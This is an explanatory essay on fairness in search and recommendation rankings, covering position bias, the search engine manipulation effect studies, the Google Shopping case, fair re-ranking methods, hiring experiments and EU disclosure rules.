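A swap test can't measure β, because a service can change an applicant's rank but not their group. A researcher could vary the name on an invented CV, but that would measure the bias only for that CV and the employers who saw it. Vardasbi and colleagues instead assume that relevance has the same distribution in both groups. They divide the underrated group's scores by several possible values of β and keep the value that makes the two distributions most alike.

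If this assumption applied to each query separately, the groups would always deserve equal exposure, and merit-based fairness would be pointless. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore pool many queries that they expect to have the same bias. The groups must then match across the pool but can differ within a single query.

They tested the method by adding artificial bias to real scores, including entrance-exam results from the Indian Institutes of Technology, grouped by gender. When β was 0.6, the exposure assigned by the proportional rule was off by a factor of 0.60 on average, where 1 means no error. The correction improved this to 0.90. Its estimate of β was slightly too low, at 0.55, so the underrated group's corrected relevance was higher than its real exam scores.

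In one dataset, the corrected rankings were worse than the biased ones unless the pool contained about 10 queries for mild bias or 100 for severe bias. The method also failed when the underrated group really was much less relevant, with average relevance about 30% of the other group's, because it treated the real difference as prejudice.

An auditor who uses this correction has to defend the assumption of equal distributions, which largely determines the result. The correction also requires a standard of relevance that doesn't depend on users' preferences. Vardasbi and colleagues accept such a standard for hiring and college admissions but not for choosing a roommate, where the user's preference defines relevance.

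### Search results that favour one candidate

The best-known experiments on how top results can affect people's choices concern elections. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and by much more in some demographic groups. The paper covers five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India.

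Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said how they would vote, then used a mock search engine and voted again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some lists began with pages favouring one candidate and others with pages favouring a rival.

The headline figures come from a measure called vote manipulation power. This is the percentage increase, from before the search to after it, in the total votes for the candidate favoured in each group. Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that people misread it as the share of voters who changed their minds. The experiment in India, just before a real election, illustrates the difference. The votes in this table are for the candidate each group's list favoured.

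| Candidate favoured | People in group | Votes before | Votes after | Gain as share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1% |
| B | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3% |
| C | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2% |

The total rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, but only 2% to 4% of each group moved. Zweig says that Epstein and Robertson reached about 20% by leaving out people who had supported the favoured candidate and then switched away. The 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups they checked, and with enough subgroups a very high value can occur by chance.

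Zweig is right about the share of voters, but the measure works as an estimate of the winning margin in a two-candidate race. If support moves from 50–50 to 60–40, one voter in ten has switched, but the favoured candidate's vote has grown by 20%, which matches the 20-point margin.

The ranking helped both candidates equally in the large online experiment, where Americans chose between two Australian politicians, although Zweig also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the candidate. When the ranking favoured candidate A, 25% of the group moved towards A, and when it favoured B, 13% moved towards B. But 6% of the control group also moved towards A, so each candidate gained 19 points from the ranking relative to the control group (25 − 6 for A and 13 + 6 for B). The effect was therefore large among people who knew little about the candidates, but it was small among Indian voters who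 knew theirs well.

### Replications, warnings and what they say about trust

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election. They also tested warnings, across three experiments with 3,600 people from 39 countries. The favoured candidate's vote grew by 39.0% without a warning, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment. It grew by 22.1% with a banner warning that the results were biased, and by 13.8% when labels also showed which candidate each result favoured.

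Only alternating the candidates' pages removed the effect completely, which is almost true by definition, since an alternating list favours neither candidate. One candidate still has to come first, so treating them equally would also require varying which one does.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a standard version of the experiment in which the favoured candidate's vote grew by 44.1%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found increases of 25.0% for views on artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. In the artificial intelligence experiment, the number of people choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, so about one person in eight moved. The participants had no strong opinions beforehand, and the artificial intelligence and fracking experiments date from 2016.

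The effect is therefore repeatable under these conditions, though Epstein took part in most of this work and a replication by a separate team would be stronger evidence. The conditions also make a large effect more likely. In the British experiment, the lists ran from pages most favourable to one candidate to pages most favourable to the other, and participants couldn't change the query. A real search engine would probably mix its results more, and voters hear about candidates from many other sources.

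These experiments don't show that trust caused the shift. Someone who opens the first few pages and reads only praise for one candidate may be persuaded without trusting the search engine, so position bias alone could explain the shift. The warnings led people to spend more time on lower results, so they may have worked by changing what people read. A better test of trust would have everyone read the same pages in the same order, but tell only half the readers that a search engine had ranked them.

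It makes little difference to a candidate who loses votes whether users overlooked the lower results or trusted the top ones more, but it matters for the remedy. Giving candidates equal exposure would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. A service also can't rely on users to resist a biased order once they notice it, because among participants who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't.

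### Clicks as evidence in the Google Shopping case

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the first ordinary result received about 35% of all clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. The highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average.

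The Commission also had evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. This comparison is more informative than the 35% figure because it measures the same result in both positions. It implies a click ratio of 2 to 1 between ranks 1 and 3, well below the 3.7 to 1 in the worked example. The example may therefore assume too steep a drop in clicks for Google's desktop pages, though the Commission says the effects are stronger on phones. The drop the Commission reports combines the effects of inattention and trust, so it can't be used to tell how much each contributed.

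The Commission's standard was equal treatment, not exposure in proportion to merit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), the Commission did not object to Google's relevance criteria as such, or to Google promoting relevant shopping results. It objected because Google demoted rivals using algorithms that it did not apply to its own service, which it also showed in prominent boxes with richer displays.

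Google appealed, and in 2021 the General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the finding of harmful effects in the markets for general search. Lawyers Week's *CJEU Case T-612/17 Google and Alphabet v Commission* reports that the court observed that rival services could never get the same placement or display as Google's, even if their results were more relevant. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case* (2025) notes that the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in a final judgment on 10 September 2024.

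Newer European rules make click evidence less necessary. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a further €460 million for ranking its own services more favourably, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google can appeal the decision. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains that the Commission no longer had to prove harm to competitors. The Commission counted pictures, featured units and interactive tools as part of ranking. Under these rules, a provider can therefore be treated unequally without moving down the list, so an audit has to record how the service displays each item as well as where.

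### The case for trusting the ranking

Trust in the top results is often reasonable because relying on an accurate ranking saves effort. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the series on search manipulation, suggests that people learn this trust from experience. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top.

This raises a serious objection to reordering results for fairness. If a service puts a weaker item first, trusting users will click it as if it were the best. The table illustrates the harm using the worked example's settings, showing clicks per 1,000 searches on two items at ranks 1 and 3.

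| Relevance of the items | Item in first place | Clicks from users who find the item relevant | Clicks from users who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | Better | 912 | 93 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | Weaker | 648 | 218 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | Better | 1,024 | 80 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | Weaker | 991 | 95 |

When one item is twice as relevant as the other, putting the weaker one first loses 264 useful clicks and more than doubles the useless ones. Alternating the two would reduce users' useful clicks by about 14%. When the items are nearly equally relevant, alternating them reduces useful clicks by less than 2%, while the provider previously ranked third gains a great deal.

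Laboratory evidence supports the concern in principle, since the Cornell students who saw Google's results in reverse order clicked worse ones. But reversing a whole page is a far more drastic change than any sensible fairness rule would make, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much swapping two similar items would hurt users.

The defence is therefore strongest when the differences in relevance are large and the service has measured them without relying on clicks that trust has inflated. For example, a user who needs a pharmacy that is open now should see the open ones first, even if this reduces the exposure of the closed ones.

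The case for trusting the top results is much weaker when items are nearly equal, because users see the order but not the size of the gaps. An applicant with a relevance of 0.80 appears above one with 0.79 just as they would above one with 0.20. A recruiter who treats first place as a sign of clear superiority is inferring more than the order supports. People who learn to trust top results through factual searches may also trust them on questions with no single right answer, such as which candidate to vote for.

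The defence fails when the company that runs the ranking applies different criteria to its own products. Google's users could not tell from the page that rival services were subject to demotions that did not apply to Google's own. Trusting the top results may have been a sensible habit, but Google had not earned that trust in the part of the page where it placed its own service.

### What to report besides exposure

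An auditor can keep exposure as the starting point and add figures that show whether trust changes the result:

- The click rate at each rank for items that independent judges consider irrelevant, and for items they consider relevant. The first rate shows how many clicks an item gets from its place alone.
- Each provider's expected clicks, and bookings, sales or interviews where the service records them.
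- The fairness result under three estimates of merit: corrected for position only, corrected for position and trust, and equal for everyone.
- Each group's click rate at the same rank and the same judged relevance, which can reveal that users underrate a group.
- The number of useful and useless clicks before and after any proposed reordering, so that the cost to users is visible.
- Whether the service ranks and displays its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's.

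The first item on this list takes the most work, because somebody has to judge a sample of items without seeing their ranks. Without those judgements, the auditor doesn't know how much users trust the list and should give a range. For two items of relevance 0.5 at ranks 1 and 3, the advantage of first place is 3 to 1 if users don't trust the ranking at all, 3.7 to 1 at the lower trust level that Vardasbi and colleagues simulated, and 4.2 to 1 at the higher one. The same provider is ahead in all three cases, so the auditor can be more confident about which provider is ahead than about the size of the lead.

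## Changing the ranking and checking who benefits

A service that wants to divide exposure differently can change the data its ranker learns from, the training itself, or the finished list. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) that unbiased training data is hard to build, and that reordering finished lists requires knowing each person's group at search time, which raises privacy concerns. Reordering is still the easiest change to add to a working service and to undo if it fails.

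### Showing group A first 53% of the time

Take the six applicants again, three men (group A) and three slightly less relevant women (group B). With the logarithmic attention curve, whichever group comes first gets an average exposure of 0.710 and the other gets 0.391. If the service shows the men first in a share p of searches and the women first in the rest, the averages are

men: 0.710p + 0.391(1 − p)

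women: 0.391p + 0.710(1 − p)

The group shown first gets an average exposure of 0.710 and the other group gets 0.391, for a total of about 1.10. Average relevance is 0.79 for the men and 0.76 for the women, so under a proportional rule the men should get 0.79/1.55 of the total, which is an average exposure of 0.561. This requires showing the men first with probability p = (0.561 − 0.391)/(0.710 − 0.391) = 0.53. Compared with always showing the men first, the men's average exposure falls by 21% and the women's rises by 38%.

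The cost to employers is much smaller. Discounted cumulative gain adds up the items' relevance, weighted by the same logarithmic curve:

DCG = Σₖ (relevance at rank k) / log₂(k + 1)

The list scores 2.581 with the men first and 2.553 with the women first. The 53–47 mix averages 2.568, which is 0.5% lower than the men-first order. Biega and colleagues use a version of the measure that replaces relevance r with 2^r − 1. With that version, the loss is 0.7%.

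The 53% figure depends on the attention curve. If attention really halves at each rank, the correct share is 51%, and a service that used 53% would give the men 11% more exposure than the women instead of the intended 4%. The figure also assumes that lower ranks are worth something. If employers interview only the first three people, the men get 14% more interviews.

For such cases, Zhang and colleagues count only the exposure of items in the top K places. During training, they penalize the ranker for the squared difference between the two groups' average exposure in those places. The finished ranker doesn't need group labels, and on standard research datasets it combined accuracy and fairness better than existing methods. However, their rule requires equal exposure for the groups, regardless of their relevance.

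### Random draws and running totals

The simplest way to carry out the 53–47 split is stochastic ranking, in which the service draws the order at random for each search. The split is right on average but can be well off over a short period. In 100 searches, the men could easily come first anywhere from 43 to 63 times.

Morik and colleagues avoid this with a controller, which works like a thermostat. It keeps a running total of each group's exposure and gives a bonus to any group that has fallen behind:

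score = relevance + λ × (t − 1) × gap

Here t is the number of the current search. The gap is how far the item's group is behind the best-served group in average exposure per unit of merit, so it is zero for the best-served group itself. λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 0.01, the six applicants appear in these orders:

| Search | Order | Bonus for each woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | AAABBB | 0 to 0.008 |
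| 4 to 6 | AABABB | 0.012 to 0.018 |
| 7 to 12 | ABABAB | 0.021 to 0.030 |
| 13 | BABABA | 0.032 |

After that, the service switches between the last two orders, using ABABAB about 57% of the time. The list loses 0.4% of its discounted cumulative gain in the long run, slightly less than with the 53–47 split, because the best man and the best woman are always in the top two.

Morik and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of searches. In this example, the men still have about 4% more exposure per unit of merit than the women after 100 searches, and 0.4% more after 1,000. A very large λ makes the order swing back and forth. With λ = 1, a single search is enough to move all three women above all three men, and the next search reverses the order. The controller also can't correct a biased estimate of merit, so it will match exposure to the biased estimate.

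The same controller can balance clicks instead of exposure. If a group gets fewer clicks because users underrate its members, the controller would compensate by raising the group's rank until its clicks caught up. It would also count clicks users make only because they trust the top results.

Biega and colleagues limit the harm to users directly. For each search, their program considers only orders that keep at least a chosen share of the original list's discounted cumulative gain, and picks the one that best evens out the totals so far. A floor of 95% rules out no order of the six applicants, since even the fully reversed order keeps 98%. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same floor would let the most relevant woman move from fourth place to third but no higher.

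### Making room for less popular items

Re-ranking can also reduce popularity bias. The usual method builds the list one place at a time and gives a bonus to items from a popularity group that has too few places so far.

Suppose half of the films in a viewer's history are hits and half are little known. The recommender scores four hits at 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, and two little-known films at 0.80 and 0.78, so the top four places would all go to hits. The service adds a bonus of 0.10 to any group whose share of the list is below its share of the history:

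1. The list is empty, so nothing gets a bonus, and the first hit wins with 0.90.
2. Little-known films now have no places, so the better one rises to 0.90 and beats the next hit, at 0.88.
3. The list is evenly split, so the hit with 0.88 wins.
4. Little-known films have one place in three, so the remaining one rises to 0.88 and beats the hit with 0.86.

The four films' original scores add up to 3.36 instead of 3.48, a loss of 3.4%. The bonus also limits how much relevance the service will give up in any one place, so if the little-known films had scored 0.60, the hits would have kept all four places.

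Because the target comes from the viewer's own history, someone who watches only hits will keep getting hits. A service that wants to help little-known filmmakers could set the same target for everyone, but its lists would match individual tastes less closely, as in the 2021 film experiments by Abdollahpouri and colleagues.

### Ranking by sampled merit

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, start from the service's uncertainty about who has the most merit, which avoids having to choose a formula that ties exposure to merit. They argue that if an applicant has a 30% chance of truly being among the best three, the service should put that applicant in the top three at least 30% of the time.

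A service can achieve this by sampling. For each search, it draws a merit value for every applicant from a probability distribution that reflects the available evidence, then sorts by the draws. Suppose the service estimated the relevance of each of the six applicants from the opinions of about 65 employers, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. The least relevant woman would then rank above the most relevant man in 24% of searches. With 6,500 employers, the standard error falls to 0.005, and this would almost never happen. Once everyone's merit is known exactly, the method sorts by merit, so it gives no extra exposure to someone known to be slightly worse.

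The method also changes who is harmed by poor information. Singh and colleagues imagine a job site that must recommend one person. It knows of one excellent candidate from the majority group, and it knows that one of n minority candidates is very slightly better, but not which one. A site that wants the best expected result recommends the majority candidate every time and has almost no reason to learn more. Under the sampling rule, it must recommend each minority candidate 1/n of the time. These recommendations are usually bad, so the site has a strong reason to find out which minority candidate is excellent.

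The rankings depend on the probability distribution, so a distribution that underrates a group will produce rankings that underrate it too. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that the assumptions at least become explicit, so others can audit them. The rule also depends only on who is better, not by how much. A funder that wants to back a project with a 1% chance of an enormous success could choose it only 1% of the time, unless the funder redefined merit as the chance of such a success.

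Randomness is easier to defend when it is used many times. If two equally promising applicants compete for a single job, a coin flip gives them the same chance beforehand, but one still doesn't get the job. If they appear in random order in a thousand searches, each comes first about 500 times. An outsider can also test statistically whether a thousand draws were random, but can't tell from one hiring decision whether the employer flipped a coin.

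### A test at a conference

Singh and colleagues tested sampled merit on a research-paper recommender at the 2020 KDD data-mining conference, which took place online. The system estimated how relevant each paper was to each participant, mostly from the words in the paper and in the participant's own publications. Reviewers had accepted every paper, so the researchers assumed that each was relevant to somebody. If a paper scored low for everyone, they treated its relevance as uncertain rather than low.

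Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system. The researchers had randomly assigned 213 of these users to lists sorted by estimated relevance and 248 to lists sorted by sampled relevance. They counted a paper as exposed when a user opened the page of five recommendations that contained it.

Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and the Gini coefficient of exposure fell from 0.330 to 0.300. The next table shows what users did.

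| Average per user | Sorted by relevance | Sorted by sampled relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks | 0.32 | 0.61 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much. That conclusion is generous, because users with the sampled lists read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars. These drops could be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. In the group with ordinary lists, 43% of users read at least one abstract. Reliably detecting a fall of one tenth in that share, to about 39%, would take about 2,100 users in each group.

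The results also don't show whether the newly exposed papers gained any readers. Exposure became more equal, which the method more or less guarantees, but authors benefit only if people read their papers.

### Do fairer lists lead to fairer hiring?

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and choose workers from lists based on data from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. They compared the platform's own order, a random order and an order from a fair ranking algorithm called Det-Greedy.

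Det-Greedy fills the list from the top, ensuring that each group has its minimum share of places at every point. With a target of one half, it would put the six applicants in the order ABABAB. This lowers the discounted cumulative gain by only 0.2%, but the men still get a third more exposure than the women because a man is always first.

The fair order generally increased the share of women whom participants selected, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. A service therefore can't assume that a result for one occupation will hold for another. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn had earlier tested a fairness method on its recruiting platform and improved its fairness measures without hurting its business measures.

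Fabris and colleagues examined the gap between exposure and selection more closely. They recruited 142 people in Europe through a crowdsourcing site, and each shortlisted candidates for ten jobs, such as warehouse specialist and paediatric nurse. Participants chose one or three people from each list of 10 or 20 invented candidates. Some candidates had European names and others had names from countries such as Morocco, India and Nigeria, but both groups had equivalent qualifications.

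They ordered the candidates in three ways. One order followed fitness ratings from people who couldn't see names, employers or universities. The other two merged separate lists of Europeans and non-Europeans, taking the next candidate from the favoured group 80% of the time. The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be shortlisted. The last column covers the jobs and page designs in which participants chose mostly from the top.

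| Order | All lists | Choices mostly from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Europeans | 22% | 41% |
| By fitness | 12% | 19% |
| Favours non-Europeans | 1% | 2% |

The two group-based orders gave their favoured groups equally large advantages in exposure. But non-Europeans were shortlisted far less often than Europeans under the order that favoured Europeans, and only as often as Europeans under the order that favoured non-Europeans. The fitness order gave the groups nearly equal exposure, yet non-Europeans were still shortlisted less often. An auditor who measured only exposure would have passed the fitness order and judged the order that produced equal shortlisting unfair to Europeans.

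Participants shortlisted 18% of non-Europeans whose education and work experience were in Europe and 17% of Europeans, but only 12% of non-Europeans who had recently migrated, so names alone don't explain the gap. The recent migrants' profiles listed foreign employers and universities, and the researchers had also described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative". This wording probably explains part of the gap, because even raters who couldn't see where candidates had worked or studied gave recent migrants lower fitness ratings (3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for Europeans). Helping these applicants use the usual job titles might therefore do more for them than moving them up the list.

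Participants chose from the bottom half of the list more often when full profiles were visible (27% of choices) than when they had to click to see the details (22%). They also did so more often for jobs where candidates were similar (31%) than for jobs where they differed more (18%). Fabris and colleagues treat the second difference as a change in position bias, but part of it must be relevance, because when candidates differ more, the people at the top of a list sorted by fitness really are better.

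Half of the participants read that an AI had selected the candidates on the list. They took 24% of their choices from the bottom half, and the others took 25%. Trust in the AI may still have played a part, because the participants who didn't read this may have assumed that a program had sorted the list anyway. In a follow-up with 12 experienced recruiters, most wrongly guessed that the order reflected years of experience or the number of matching skills.

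Crowdworkers have less at stake than a recruiter, and real fairness methods make smaller changes than an 80–20 preference, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over. But the recruiters' comments suggest that the problem exists outside the experiment. Four said they would look for candidates who already lived near the job, and one called relocation "usually risky and costly", a concern that changing the ranking does not address.

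### When the same exposure earns different amounts

Equal exposure can also lead to unequal income because attention is worth more at some times than at others. Suppose two equally good restaurants take turns in first place, which has an exposure of 1, while second place has 0.5. One is first at noon and the other at 3 p.m., when each view brings in a fifth as much money.

| | Exposure at noon | Exposure at 3 p.m. | Total exposure | Income |
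|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant X | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Restaurant Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |

X earns 57% more from the same total exposure. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose making cumulative income, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. They calculate income by multiplying exposure by the value of one unit of exposure in the current context. That value changes over time, but doubling a restaurant's exposure at noon still doubles its noon income, even though the paper's subtitle refers to "non-linear time-income functions".

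Their ranking method estimates how each placement would change the accumulated imbalance in income. It divided income more fairly than existing methods they had adapted for the purpose, and its rankings were of competitive quality. The researchers simulated the income from patterns in advertising and shopping logs. A service that already records sales could check whether the problem is serious by comparing providers' income per unit of exposure at different hours.

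### How to check a change

The service should first write down which provider outcome it hopes to improve and how large a loss to users it would accept. Otherwise it can choose whichever measure happened to move in the right direction. Then it can run the test in these steps:

1. Assign users at random to the old or the new ranking, and keep each user in the same group throughout. If providers can sell out, as hotels do, assign whole cities instead, because a booking under one ranking removes a room from the other.
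2. Log every item on the page, its rank, the layout, the time and how far the user scrolled. With a stochastic ranking, also log the probability of the order shown, which analysts need to correct the resulting clicks.
3. Record what happened after the click, such as a sale, a refund, an interview or a job offer, along with the provider's income where possible.
4. Compare the providers' exposure, clicks and final outcomes under the two rankings. Report the results for each group and for the worst-off tenth of providers, since a group's average can rise because two or three members did very well.
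5. Compare how often users found what they wanted, had to search again, cancelled an order or stopped using the service. Do this separately for users with mainstream and niche tastes.

The test should run long enough to detect a change in the rarest outcome that matters. Suppose recruiters shortlist 17% of the candidates in a group. Detecting a relative change of 10% in that rate, such as a rise to 18.7%, takes about 7,800 appearances by members of the group under each ranking, and more if the same recruiters make many of the decisions. Hires are rarer than shortlistings, so they need a larger sample. The test should also cover whole weeks and last until the ranker has retrained on the new clicks at least once. Each ranking needs separate training data, because otherwise the clicks on one would influence the other.

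Several patterns suggest that a fix has failed:

- The gap in exposure closes but the gap in sales or interviews doesn't. The cause is then probably in how users judge the providers, or in how the page presents them.
- A controller's bonus keeps growing. The target may be impossible, for example because the group has too few members among the items available for ranking.
- The order changes drastically from one search to the next, which means that the correction is too strong.
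- The gap returns as soon as the service switches the correction off. The ranker has not learned anything new about the providers it had been overlooking.
- Users scroll further, search again or cancel more often, even though the number of clicks is steady.

### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those of small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The explanation must be in plain language and cover the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

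Sellers have similar rights under a 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses. The regulation also requires platforms to disclose whether paying can improve a seller's rank, but it doesn't require them to reveal their algorithms. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so an auditor should check which parts still apply.

Neither law requires platforms to publish how much exposure each provider or group receives. However, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks such as discrimination, and they would need the logs from a test like the one above.
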